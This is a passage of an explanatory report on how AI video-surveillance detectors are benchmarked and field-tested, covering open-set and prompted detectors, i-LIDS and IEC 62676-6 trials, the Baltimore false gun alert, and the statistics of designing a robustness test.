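An older military exercise shows the same gap in test coverage. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. In DARPA's Squad X programme, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it by moving in other ways or hiding their outlines, and the system detected none of them. It could have scored well on more footage of walking Marines without revealing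 this weakness. The story rests on one official's recollection, and Scharre said it did not show what AI could do in 2023.

### Detectors built to flag unknown objects

Open-set detectors have to find the known objects and also flag the unknown ones. To test them, Zhang and colleagues relabelled 890 everyday photographs. They treated COCO's 80 categories as known, which gave 4,943 known objects, and marked 1,853 others as unknown. They compared their own method, NAN-SPOT, with four earlier detectors:

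| Detector | Average precision, known objects | Unknown objects found | Errors in which an unknown object got a known label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7 | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| CAT | 49.9 | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| PROB | 48.4 | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.6 | 37.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3 | 39.2% | 308 |

CAT did best on known objects but mislabelled unknown ones most often, which a buyer who saw only the first score would miss. The counts in the last column are useful only for comparing detectors. They can't be read as shares of the 1,853 unknown objects, because three of them are larger than that total.

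Even the best detector found only about two in five unknown objects. The measure requires boxes to fit closely, which lowers the figure. But Zhang and colleagues kept the 100 boxes most likely to contain an object in each picture, although pictures averaged fewer than eight labelled objects. A guard couldn't check 100 boxes per picture, and a shorter list would probably contain fewer of the unknown objects.

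NAN-SPOT adds a small program to an ordinary detector without retraining it. For each box, it takes the numbers in the detector's last hidden layer and calculates

NAN = sum of their absolute values / how many of them are above zero

For a layer with only the four values 2, −1, 3 and −2, the result would be 8 / 2 = 4. Strong activity in a few places gives a high value, which Zhang and colleagues expected to indicate an object of some kind. A random forest, a collection of 100 simple decision trees, combines this value with the detector's confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the picture's edges. Training took about a minute on roughly 400 pictures, compared with 140 to 476 hours for the other four.

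The extra signal helps because unknown objects and background get similar ordinary confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how far, on average, the scores of one group would have to move to match another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between unknown objects and background was 0.13 using confidence and 0.54 using the combined score. The hidden-layer value contributed little, since the method still found 37.4 per cent of the unknown objects without it.

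Results on photographs of everyday scenes are only a rough guide to how a detector will perform in a yard. On a few pictures of real roads, OW-DETR overlooked traffic barriers and reported a train that wasn't there, while NAN-SPOT flagged barriers as unknown. Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures as illustrations, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate.

In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from driving video by inserting about 670 three-dimensional models of objects outside the usual driving categories. Each object stayed in place as the car and the traffic moved. The test contains 980 unknown objects in 21,300 pictures from five cameras. Current methods still had substantial trouble locating the objects and recognising the same one from one moment or camera to the next. A surveillance system that searches only where something has moved would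 have an additional problem with objects like these, because they stand still.

### Asking for objects by name

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list of categories with text that the user types. The software converts a phrase such as "deer" into a list of numbers and compares it with regions of the picture. Training on captioned pictures has given matching words and images similar numbers, so the detector can search for a new category without extra training. This is an improvement for the factory yard, where an installer who gets false alarms from deer can add "deer" as a category so that the animals get their own label.

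A prompted detector looks for a deer only if someone thinks to include it in the prompt. *NEST* describes these detectors as suited to targets known in advance, as when a user asks for "the bottle", and *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) likewise notes that they need a list of names from the user. Some detectors run without a prompt, but they choose names from a large built-in vocabulary. This makes unknown objects rarer but doesn't settle what to do with one.

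The wording of the prompt also matters. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) changed only the prompt, for example from "bicycle" to "bike" or "a photo of a bicycle". The table gives average precision on 800 COCO pictures over 30 categories, with the best and worst wordings chosen separately for each category.

| Detector | Average over wordings | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
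| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 47.9 | 67.7 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 80.2 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have nearly the same average, but Grounding DINO's results depend far more on how the user words the request. Its gap between the best and worst wording was 38 points for people and 47 for cars, the two categories that matter most to a surveillance system. OWLv2's gap for cars was 10 points, so a detector can use text without being this sensitive to wording.

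Some of the gap may come from prompts that differ slightly in meaning. When Thakur and Singhal kept only the prompts that two raters both judged equivalent and natural, OWL-ViT's gap fell from 19.8 to 7.7 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 23.4 to 22.4.

A different word can also move a detection across the threshold. In one picture, OWL-ViT drew the same box around someone at a food truck whether it was asked for "human" or "person", but it scored the box 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". With the threshold at 0.10, a system that asked for "human" would have missed them. Thakur and Singhal also asked OWL-ViT for things that weren't in the picture, and 3.6 per cent of these queries still returned at least one box above that threshold. For 176 of 2,799 combinations of picture and absent category, whether this happened depended on the wording.

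Running several wordings of a prompt and combining the results helps some detectors. One method, which favours boxes that appear under several prompts, raised Grounding DINO's score from 75.2 to 78.2, but it lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 points on a second collection with less common objects. It also needs a separate run for each wording, which is a lot of computation for a camera that processes ten frames a second.

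People don't find good prompts reliably either. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 participants typed prompts for 507 objects of 12 types, and two detectors tried each prompt. Participants succeeded on the first attempt for 55.2 per cent of the objects and within five attempts for 78.3 per cent. For six unfamiliar parts from a construction kit, the success rate was 57.0 per cent. The participants could see the object and learned at once whether their prompt had worked. An installer writing a prompt for something that may enter the yard next winter can't see the object or get that immediate feedback.

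Broad prompts such as "vehicle" might get around this. Thakur and Singhal got lower scores with broad words, but they counted a box as correct only if it matched the narrower category, such as a bicycle, so a correctly detected bus counted as an error. Their scores therefore don't show whether "vehicle" would work for a traffic count. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found that every detector it tested on street scenes missed some real objects at a threshold of 0.1 and depended strongly on the prompt.

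### A snack bag and a gun detector

Some systems set a low threshold and rely on people to reject the mistakes. One such system, made by Omnilert, searches footage from schools' existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about a student waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile for CNN, reported that the object was an empty bag of chips.

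The order of events comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a state school safety officer with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
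| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police approached with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the student. The human reviewers had identified the false alarm about 15 minutes earlier, but the principal hadn't noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* describes the later investigation by Maryland's education inspector general. Fifteen people received the notification. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

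The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near the hip, and not to the bag. But an Omnilert spokesperson said that the bag had looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image.

Four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students say in the lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the school district's timeline and Omnilert's statement.

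In that statement, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This choice has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, by the inspector general's count, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. The students' lawyer estimates 12 false positives a day across the county. With the district's roughly 7,000 cameras, that would be about one per camera every 19 months, a rate that would look excellent in a test of a single camera.

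The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive each alert, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

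## What existing tests and field trials measure

Researchers produced most of the scores reported so far by running a classifier or detector on labelled pictures or video clips. A buyer also needs to know how a complete system behaves, including its tracking, its rules and the alarm that reaches the guard. In 2006, Britain's Home Office launched a programme for testing complete systems, and an international standard with a similar purpose appeared in February 2026. Both compare a system's alarms with a list of events that people have marked in recorded footage.

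### The i-LIDS scenarios

The Home Office called its programme i-LIDS, short for Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011) defines six scenarios:

| Scenario | What the system should report |
|---|---|
| Sterile zone | A person between two security fences |
| Parked vehicle | A vehicle that has stood in a no-parking zone for more than 60 seconds, or a person who then gets out of it |
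| Abandoned baggage | An object still lying in an underground station more than 60 seconds after its owner left the area |
| Doorway | A person entering or leaving |
| New technologies | People, swimmers or boats, filmed with thermal or infrared cameras |
| Multiple-camera tracking | The position of one chosen person on a network of five airport cameras |

Each of the first four scenarios had three sets of about 24 hours of footage. The camera crews filmed at different times of day and in different weather. Manufacturers could obtain two of the sets to develop and check their software, and the Home Office kept the third private for its trials.

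The sterile zone scenario is the closest to the factory yard. Two cameras each watched a strip of grass beside a fence, and actors approached the fence alone or in pairs. They walked, ran, crept, carried a ladder, crouched, crawled, dragged themselves along the ground or rolled sideways. A standard test target placed where the actor left the zone would have filled 10 to 30 per cent of the image height. Few of the actors can therefore have appeared as small as the 4 per cent of image height that Axis accepts in perfect conditions.

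The footage also included things that might set off a false alarm, such as foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the lens, a flickering light and the shadow of the fence. This partly tests how a system handles unknown objects, because a fox should not raise an alarm. But the system did not have to identify what had set off an alarm. A system that labelled a crawling intruder a vehicle still got full credit if it raised an alarm.

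### How the Home Office matched alarms to events

A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Suppose a person enters the zone and stays there for 20 seconds, while the system raises four alarms:

| Seconds after the person enters | How the Home Office counted the alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 | Correct detection |
| 7 | Ignored, because the system had already detected the event |
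| 13 | False alarm |
| 15 | Ignored, because it counted at most one false alarm every five seconds |

The alarm at 13 seconds counts as false even though the intruder is still there. If the first alarm had come at 13 seconds, the system would have been scored with one missed detection and one false alarm for the same person, though a guard might still have caught the intruder.

The Home Office also ignored the first five minutes of each sequence, which gave the software time to adapt to the scene. This is reasonable for a fixed camera that runs all year, but it means the trial did not measure how a system behaves just after a restart.

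### The weighted F1 score

The Home Office combined the results into one number. Let a be the number of events detected, b the number of false alarms and c the number of events missed. Recall and precision are then:

recall r = a / (a + c)

precision p = a / (a + b)

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

The constant α, which the Home Office called the recall bias, sets how much recall counts compared with precision. At α = 1 they count equally. In the guide's example, a system with recall of 0.40, precision of 0.80 and α of 0.55 scores 1.55 × 0.32 / 0.84, or 0.59.

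Manufacturers could enter a system for either of two roles. In the "operational alert" role, a person responds to each alarm as it happens, and α was 0.65 for the sterile zone. In the "event recording" role, alarms only start a recording for someone to check later, so false alarms matter less, and α was 75. The next table compares two invented systems in a trial with 100 intrusions.

| | System A | System B |
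|---|---|---|
| Intrusions detected | 98 | 85 |
| False alarms | 30 | 3 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| F1 for alerts, α = 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| F1 for recording, α = 75 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

System B scores higher than System A in the alert role, although it misses 15 intruders and A misses only 2. An α below 1 gives precision more weight than recall, and the Home Office used a value below 1 for alerts in all four of its original alarm-based scenarios. Omnilert favored recall over precision for its school gun detector.

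Precision also depends on how many intrusions the actors staged. If system B raised its three false alarms in 24 hours of footage, it would raise about 1,100 a year at that rate. On a site with one real intruder a year, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine, although the system's precision in the trial was 0.97. The trial footage included many deliberate difficulties, so a quiet site might see fewer false alarms. Still, a buyer would learn more from false alarms per day than from precision.

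### What "primary" approval meant

To enter a trial, a manufacturer had to test its system on the public test footage and report an F1 score of at least 0.7. It then lent the system to the Home Office, which tested it on the private footage. Systems that scored high enough went into a catalogue of approved equipment for government and critical infrastructure.

"Primary" was the highest classification and allowed a manufacturer to use the i-LIDS logo in its advertising. In 2007, software from the London company Ipsotek was approved at a lower grade, as a "secondary" system for alerts in the sterile zone (SecurityWorldMarket, *Ipsotek wins home office approval*, 2007). Each approval therefore covered one scenario and one role.

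The Home Office did not publish the pass marks, although it told manufacturers that approval required a score much higher than 0.7. Buyers who saw the logo knew that the system had passed, but not how many intruders it had missed.

Manufacturers also had to optimise their systems for each camera view in the scenario. The trial was therefore closer to Bose's single-scene test than to Bose's new-scene test, where errors were far more common. A primary system could be excellent on the two sterile-zone views and much worse on a third.

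The tracking scenario was stricter about the boxes. The Home Office compared the centre of the system's box with the centre of the true box and allowed an error of at most half the true box's shorter side. For the person in the yard, whose box is 30 pixels wide and 80 high, that is 15 pixels. A shadow that stretches the box 70 pixels to one side moves its centre by 35 pixels, so the frame would count as both a miss and a false detection. A system that lost the person for more than four seconds failed the whole track.

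The sterile-zone trial would not penalise the same error if an alarm still came in time. The Home Office no longer offers the harder tracking evaluation because of a lack of submissions, according to its web page for the programme, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*.

### Four approved systems, attack by attack

A doctoral thesis shows what an approval could hide. Tsifouti (2016), in *Image usefulness of compressed surveillance footage with different scene contents*, played 110 staged attacks from the sterile-zone footage to four systems with government approval. Tsifouti did not name the systems, and grouped the attacks by their features to find which ones lowered detection:

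| Feature of the attack | Attacks with this feature | Systems that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 20 | All four |
| Running in a crouch | 11 | All four |
| Close to the camera, about 10 metres away | 37 | All four |
| Strong contrast with the grass | 9 | Three |
| Dragging the body along the ground | 7 | Two |
| Rolling like a log | 3 | Two |

Low postures affected some of the systems, as expected from the shape rule, but running affected all of them, possibly because a runner crosses the zone quickly and gives the tracker fewer frames. For the close attacks, Tsifouti suggests that some systems mistook the large shape for a spider on the lens and ignored it.

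The rows for low postures are based on very few attacks, and only three actors' approaches used the log roll. All the actors wore white or green. The footage was easier for these systems than footage from a new site would be, because it came from public datasets that manufacturers could use during development.

Tsifouti played every clip ten times. Each system detected some attacks on some plays and missed the same attacks on others. Small amounts of noise in the video signal or random steps in the software could cause this. A single run can therefore make a system look slightly better or worse than it is.

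Most false alarms came from one 45-minute clip without any intruder. It showed a sunny day with small clouds, so the light kept changing and shadows moved through the fence. On one version of this clip, one system averaged 21 false alarms per play, or 28 an hour. Averaging the results across all ten clips without attacks would make the problem look much smaller.

### Compressed video and late alarms

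The Home Office ran its trials on nearly uncompressed video, but most installed systems compress video to save storage and network capacity. *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video* (Mahendrarajah, 2011) tested a system with primary approval on compressed clips from the sterile zone. The system took longer to raise alarms as compression increased, but detection did not fall linearly with compression. Mahendrarajah described the results as preliminary, and they cover only one system.

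Under the i-LIDS rules, a delay lowers a system's score if it pushes alarms past the ten-second limit. Suppose a system detects 90 of 100 intrusions and raises 10 false alarms, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 0.90. If compression delays five of the correct alarms beyond ten seconds, those five count as both misses and false alarms. The system then has 85 detections, 15 misses and 15 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.85. For a guard, the effect of the delay depends on how far an intruder can get in the extra seconds.

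Tsifouti later tested four systems and found that, at 25 frames per second, compressing the video from about 96 megabits per second to between 0.2 and 2 hardly changed the share of attacks they detected. This does not contradict the earlier study, because Tsifouti counted any alarm raised while the intruder was in the zone, so a slightly later alarm could still count as correct.

Lowering the frame rate did more harm. Tsifouti, Triantaphillidou and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scene content parameters, compression, and frame rate*, reported that performance fell when they cut the rate from 25 frames per second to 5. In the thesis, the effect varied by system. At the lower rate, two of the four also detected significantly fewer attacks as compression increased, while another did about as well as before. An installer who changes the recording settings to save disk space could therefore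 weaken an approved system without changing the analytics software.

### The end of i-LIDS

The Home Office stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014 and withdrew the user guide. BRE, a British testing company, continued testing systems on the sterile zone. But according to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, that programme "has been shut down", and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government body then responsible for it, planned to consult until April 2025 on a replacement.

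Crouwell, who ran a company that sold security systems, argued in *How useful is the Home Office's i-LIDS video analytics tests* that the trials suited traditional CCTV and software on a separate computer, while manufacturers were moving to network cameras that analyse their own pictures. The guide supports part of this industry view. The Home Office sent each system an analogue video signal through a cable, whereas a camera with built-in analytics takes its pictures through its own lens.

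### The 2026 international standard

The international standard IEC 62676-6, which IEC published on 18 February 2026, covers many more tasks than i-LIDS did. It applies to the analysis of both live and recorded video, and IEC divides the subject into three parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Core capability | Classifying objects and detecting simple activity, such as stopping or moving in a certain direction |
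| Complex capability | Recognising situations such as loitering, perimeter intrusion, a person down, an abandoned object or a fire |
| Degree of difficulty | Repeating the tests under the stresses of real operating conditions |

The basic IEC procedure resembles that of i-LIDS. A tester plays footage in which people have already marked the events, then compares the system's alarm file with the file of marks, called the ground truth. A spreadsheet calculates a grade from the counts. IEC also describes a set-up for testing without ground truth.

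Much of the IEC standard's material comes from national schemes. An annex describes test sequences from a Chinese industry library for ten functions, including line crossing, intrusion, loitering, counting and object classification. Other parts cover a Korean method and reuse scenarios from the former British i-LIDS programme. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

The classification test could fill a gap left by the sterile zone test, because it covers labels as well as alarms. IEC includes an example of a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often objects of each true class receive each label. If 100 people cross the yard and the system labels 90 as people and 6 as vehicles but fails to report the other 4, an alarm for anything that moves would catch 96 of them, while an alarm only for people would catch 90.

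Such a table shows how a system handles unknown objects, like deer, only if the test footage includes them. The IEC's headings for the classification test do not mention objects outside the system's categories.

For the degree of difficulty, IEC uses six headings:

- indoor scenes
- outdoor scenes
- night
- cloudy conditions, meaning poor light or strong shadows
- shake, from vibration or wind
- obscuration

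Shake, shadows and obscuration are all among the causes of error described earlier.

None of the six headings mentions camera angle, body pose or unfamiliar objects, though IEC's detailed criteria under them could still vary the angle or include crouching people. "Person down" is one of the situations to recognise, so a system may have to detect someone lying on the ground. But testing that function does not show whether an intrusion alarm works when the intruder crawls.

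Grades that don't account for camera angle may not carry over between sites. A system that relies on shape could earn a good grade for outdoor scenes on footage from a low camera, then label approaching cars as people when it runs on a roof camera.

### A screen in front of the camera

Annex T of the standard describes how to test cameras with built-in analytics, which Crouwell thought i-LIDS neglected. The camera films an LED monitor as the test target. One illustration is titled "Typical detection based on aspect ratio and size". Others show a mask for confirming the object's class, and human-shaped "mimics" for correcting the aspect ratio.

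The shape rule still appears in a 2026 standard as a typical detection method. The annex that describes it is "informative", IEC's term for guidance without requirements. Manufacturers therefore don't have to use the ratio, and a learned detector could take the same test.

The mimics matter because a monitor can distort shapes. If the screen stretches the picture sideways by 20 per cent, the height-to-width ratio of the person in the yard falls from 2.7 to 2.2 and that of the car from 0.4 to 0.3. A system with its limit at 1 would still classify both correctly, but one with a limit of 2.5 would no longer recognise the person. The mounting height of the camera under test hardly matters, since the footage keeps the look-down angle of the camera that recorded it.

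### Adoption in Europe

The European electrical standards body CENELEC approved the standard without changes on 25 March 2026. Its members, the national committees of countries such as France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to the European edition of the IEC text.

These deadlines apply to the standards bodies and do not by themselves oblige camera makers to have their products tested. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation (EVS, 2026). Based on that entry, a manufacturer gets no obvious legal benefit from passing the tests, but a buyer can still make a grade a condition of purchase.

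### Eight months outdoors

Recorded footage makes a test repeatable, but a short recording cannot include every condition at a site. British trials of other perimeter sensors, such as those mounted on a fence or buried in the ground, last much longer. Under NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes* (2023), most trials last 250 to 254 days, and testers measure both the detection rate in staged attacks and the false alarm rate.

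Each i-LIDS scenario gave a system about one day of footage. That day might miss a month of low winter sun or a spider that returns every autumn night, while an eight-month trial would have a good chance of including them. A weakness of the long trial is that two products tested in different years face different weather.

NPSA also grades products in three classes, according to the ability of the attackers they can resist. These classes address the weakness that the Marines exposed in DARPA's exercise. A single F1 score combines results for easy and difficult intruders, so a product can score well by catching the easy ones.

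An NPSA approval lasts two years. To renew it, the manufacturer sends the laboratory a list of changes to the product, which the laboratory assesses in about two days. If the changes are serious enough, NPSA can require a partial or full re-evaluation. That approach would suit learned detectors, whose behaviour can change with a software update even if the camera stays the same. NPSA reported in December 2023 that only its scheme for sensors mounted on barriers was open to new products.

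Independent product tests tend to be shorter. A reader commenting on IPVM, a trade publication that tests security cameras, objected that its testers worked in whatever weather they had that day, while analytics must run all year. The reader had seen systems work well for a while and then develop a serious fault after their surroundings changed. The reader proposed testing every camera on a library of difficult recordings, as i-LIDS had done.

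### Checking the installed system

An installer can also test the camera where it will be used. In Britain, BSI's *Design, installation, commissioning and maintenance of detection-activated video surveillance systems (VSS)* (2022) is a code of practice for systems in which a detector triggers the video. The certification body NSI (2021) includes in its audit against the code the visual and functional testing done at commissioning, before handover to the customer.

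This kind of test uses the site's real mounting height, lens and background, which neither the i-LIDS footage nor a monitor can reproduce. In the factory yard, an installer could walk and crawl from the fence to the door, drive a car straight at the camera, and find out within an hour whether the car sets off the alarm for people. The result would apply only to the light and weather during the test, so an afternoon test would not cover sensor noise at two in the morning.

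## What a robustness test would have to contain

A system can do well in the existing tests and still fail at a camera angle missing from their footage. A robustness test therefore has to measure how errors change across the conditions a system will face after installation. The owner of the factory yard, for example, plans cameras on the gatepost, on a wall and on the roof, and wants an alarm for any person in the yard at night but none for vehicles or animals.

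### The conditions at the site

The tester starts with a list of the conditions that are likely to matter:

| Factor | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Look-down angle | 4°, 16°, 30°, 55° |
| Pose | People: walking, crouching, crawling, rolling. Everything else: moving towards the camera, away from it, across the view, diagonally |
| Distance, as the height of a standing person in the picture | 200, 86 or 43 pixels |
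| Light | Day, dusk, lamps, infrared only |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog |
| Object | One person, two people side by side, car, van, deer, delivery robot |

The angles come from the projection table. An approaching car's box becomes as tall as it is wide at 4 degrees, and near 55 degrees it has the same proportions as a person's. The deer and the robot fit none of the system's categories. A life-size model on a trolley could stand in for the deer.

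Distance needs some care in the test because it is tied to the viewing angle. To look down at 55 degrees on someone 40 metres away along the ground, a camera would have to be 57 metres up. A zoom lens avoids this problem because it can make a nearby person appear as small or as large as the test requires.

The list gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 6 combinations, or 3,456.

### Testing pairs of conditions

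Pairwise testing reduces that number by using a shorter list of set-ups in which every pair of values, such as "crawling" and "fog", occurs together at least once. The six factors form 237 such pairs, and each set-up covers 15 of them. The list needs at least 24 set-ups, because there are 24 pairs of an object and a pose, and each set-up can contain only one.

The idea of testing factors in combination comes from ordinary software. NIST, the American standards institute, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors cause most failures and that nearly all failures involve no more than six. But many failures appear only when three or more factors coincide, so NIST considers testing only pairs of factors insufficient.

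The shape rule's error with approaching cars depends on the object, its direction and the look-down angle together. The yard has 96 combinations of object, pose and angle, and 24 set-ups can include only 24 of them. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 96 set-ups. Adding only the combinations that the geometry shows to be difficult, such as a car approaching at 55 degrees, would take fewer.

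Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how many failures a test misses when it applies each change alone. They gave vision-language models photographs with a question about each, then degraded the photograph, the question or both, in 400 combinations per question. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave a wrong answer under at least one combination for 26 to 29 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly under every change applied alone.

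With 25 tests per question, pairwise lists found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 per cent, and starting with combinations that had defeated other models found about 80 per cent. A tester with failure records from other camera systems should therefore start with the conditions that caused those failures. The test should also include milder conditions, because 11 to 14 per cent of the questions that passed all the strongest combinations failed at a milder one. These percentages come from tests on typed questions, so they probably don't carry over to surveillance.

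Software can also estimate the results of untested combinations. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of people at a steep angle and 80 per cent in poor light. If the two difficulties act independently, it should detect 72 per cent when they occur together. A measured result of 50 per cent would show that they make each other worse. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) trained a small model on tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results with three or four. The error in estimated average performance was below 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs. The study covered image and text classifiers, and a good estimate of the average can still miss one bad combination. The yard's tester could use the method to decide where to send the actors, but would still need to test with them.

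### How many trials are enough

If a system detects a share p of intruders and the trials are independent, the chance that it detects all of n intruders is pⁿ. With p at 0.90, that chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 trials and 4.7 per cent for 29. A perfect run of 29 would therefore be unlikely, with odds below one in twenty, unless the true rate were above 90 per cent. Testers describe this as support for 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence. A miss raises the number of trials required:

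| Detection rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) sets a similar goal of 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence for alarms around nuclear sites. It accepts 30 detections in 30 trials, 39 in 40 or 48 in 50. The last two are slightly too lenient for 95 per cent confidence, which allows at most a 5 per cent chance that a system detecting exactly 90 per cent of intruders would pass. Such a system would reach at least 39 in 40 about 8 per cent of the time, and at least 48 in 50 about 11 per cent of the time.

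These figures apply only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Fifty-nine detections of people walking in daylight do not support a claim about people crawling in fog. Testing every combination in the yard 59 times would take 203,904 trials, which at two minutes each is about 6,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. But repeating 24 set-ups 59 times would take 1,416 trials, or about 47 hours.

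Each object has four set-ups, so only eight of the 24 set-ups involve people, which gives 472 detection trials. A system that detects 99 per cent of intruders would miss about five in those trials, and its chance of missing none is below 1 per cent. The tester therefore has to decide before the test how many misses to allow, because even an excellent system would almost certainly fail if none were allowed.

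The trials also have to be independent. One actor repeating the same walk 59 times provides much less information than 59 different approaches. The NRC advises testing the sections of a perimeter in random order. If one section were always tested in the morning and another in the afternoon, a difference in their results might be due only to the time of day.

### False alarms

In the other 16 set-ups, the system succeeds if it raises no alarm. Fifty-nine trials are far too few for these set-ups, because a camera records many more harmless objects than intruders.

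Suppose the owner has 100 cameras, each of which sees 1,000 moving objects a day. If the software wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1 per cent of them, the guards get 100 false alarms a day. With one intruder a month and a detection rate of 95 per cent, about one alarm in 3,200 is real. The next table shows what happens when either error rate improves:

| False alarms per object | Intruders detected | False alarms a month | Real alarms |
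|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 3,040 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 3,040 | 1 in 3,070 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 304 | 1 in 320 |

Better detection matters to the one intruder, but it hardly changes what the guards see.

A test that records no false alarms can still put an upper limit on their rate. At an average of λ false alarms a day, the chance of seeing none in T camera-days is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. At that threshold, T camera-days without a false alarm put the limit at about 3/T a day. One such day, about the length of a single set of i-LIDS footage, gives a limit of three a day, and thirty days give a limit of one every ten days.

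The same arithmetic applies to objects. Supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless objects without a false alarm, which one busy camera can record in three days. A rate of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 objects, or 30 camera-days. This part of the test needs no actors, because the cameras can record ordinary traffic.

But false alarms tend to come in clusters, so three quiet days reveal little about a stormy one. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, includes a radar screenshot from a brief rain shower with about 100 unwanted alarms and one real one. Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, prepared the plan for the US Department of Energy. It is for testing an alarm system that combines radar, laser scanning and thermal cameras with video analytics. Russell also cites the nuclear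 regulator's design goal of no more than two unwanted alarms a day per perimeter zone. If each of the owner's 100 cameras covered one zone, a system that met this goal could still send the guards 200 a day.

### Cameras left out of training

A fixed camera films the same background for months, and one passing animal or person can appear in dozens of almost identical frames. If a developer divides the frames at random between training and testing, many test frames will be near copies of training frames. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, avoided this by grouping similar frames and putting each group entirely in either training or testing.

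Published datasets can have the same fault. Venkat and Anjali checked a repackaged version of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises, and found that 66 of its 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Removing the copies changed their results by less than one point because they had already kept whole locations out of training.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested how well programs that flag unusual video frames work in a new scene. The programs learned from normal footage of one place. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.5, they averaged 0.704 on new footage from the same collection of video and 0.499 on other collections. DINOv2, the image model that scored highest on familiar scenes, scored lowest on unfamiliar ones.

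With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the unusual frames, the median false alarm rate was 31,931 an hour. That rate counts individual frames, out of 36,000 an hour, and a guard would see a run of flagged frames as one alarm. Rashidi's results show that a score from familiar cameras can be useless for predicting how a program will do on a new one. But the programs were deliberately simple, so the results don't show how a commercial product would do.

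For a claim about new sites, the sample size is the number of cameras, however many frames each one records. If 29 unfamiliar cameras all reach the required score, this supports the claim that at least 90 per cent of similar cameras would, provided the tester didn't pick easy ones. A single site with many people can also dominate a pooled score. In Venkat and Anjali's cleaned version of HERIDAL, one of the 15 locations had 1,312 of the 3,091 people.

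### The worst condition beside the average

An average can hide a failure in one condition. If a system detects 99 per cent of people in 23 conditions and 40 per cent in a 24th, its average is still 96.5 per cent. An intruder who knows about the weak condition can exploit it and have a 60 per cent chance of going undetected.

The test report should therefore give the lowest score as well as the average. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. Each model's score under its worst type of image damage predicted its performance in real bad weather slightly better than its average score did.

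When the samples are small, the lowest score depends partly on luck. Suppose a system detects 95 per cent of people in all 24 conditions and the tester runs ten trials in each. At least one condition will score 8 out of 10 or lower in about nine out of ten such tests. The tester should repeat the worst condition with new trials before concluding that the system is weak there.

### Synthetic scenes, altered pictures and staged trials

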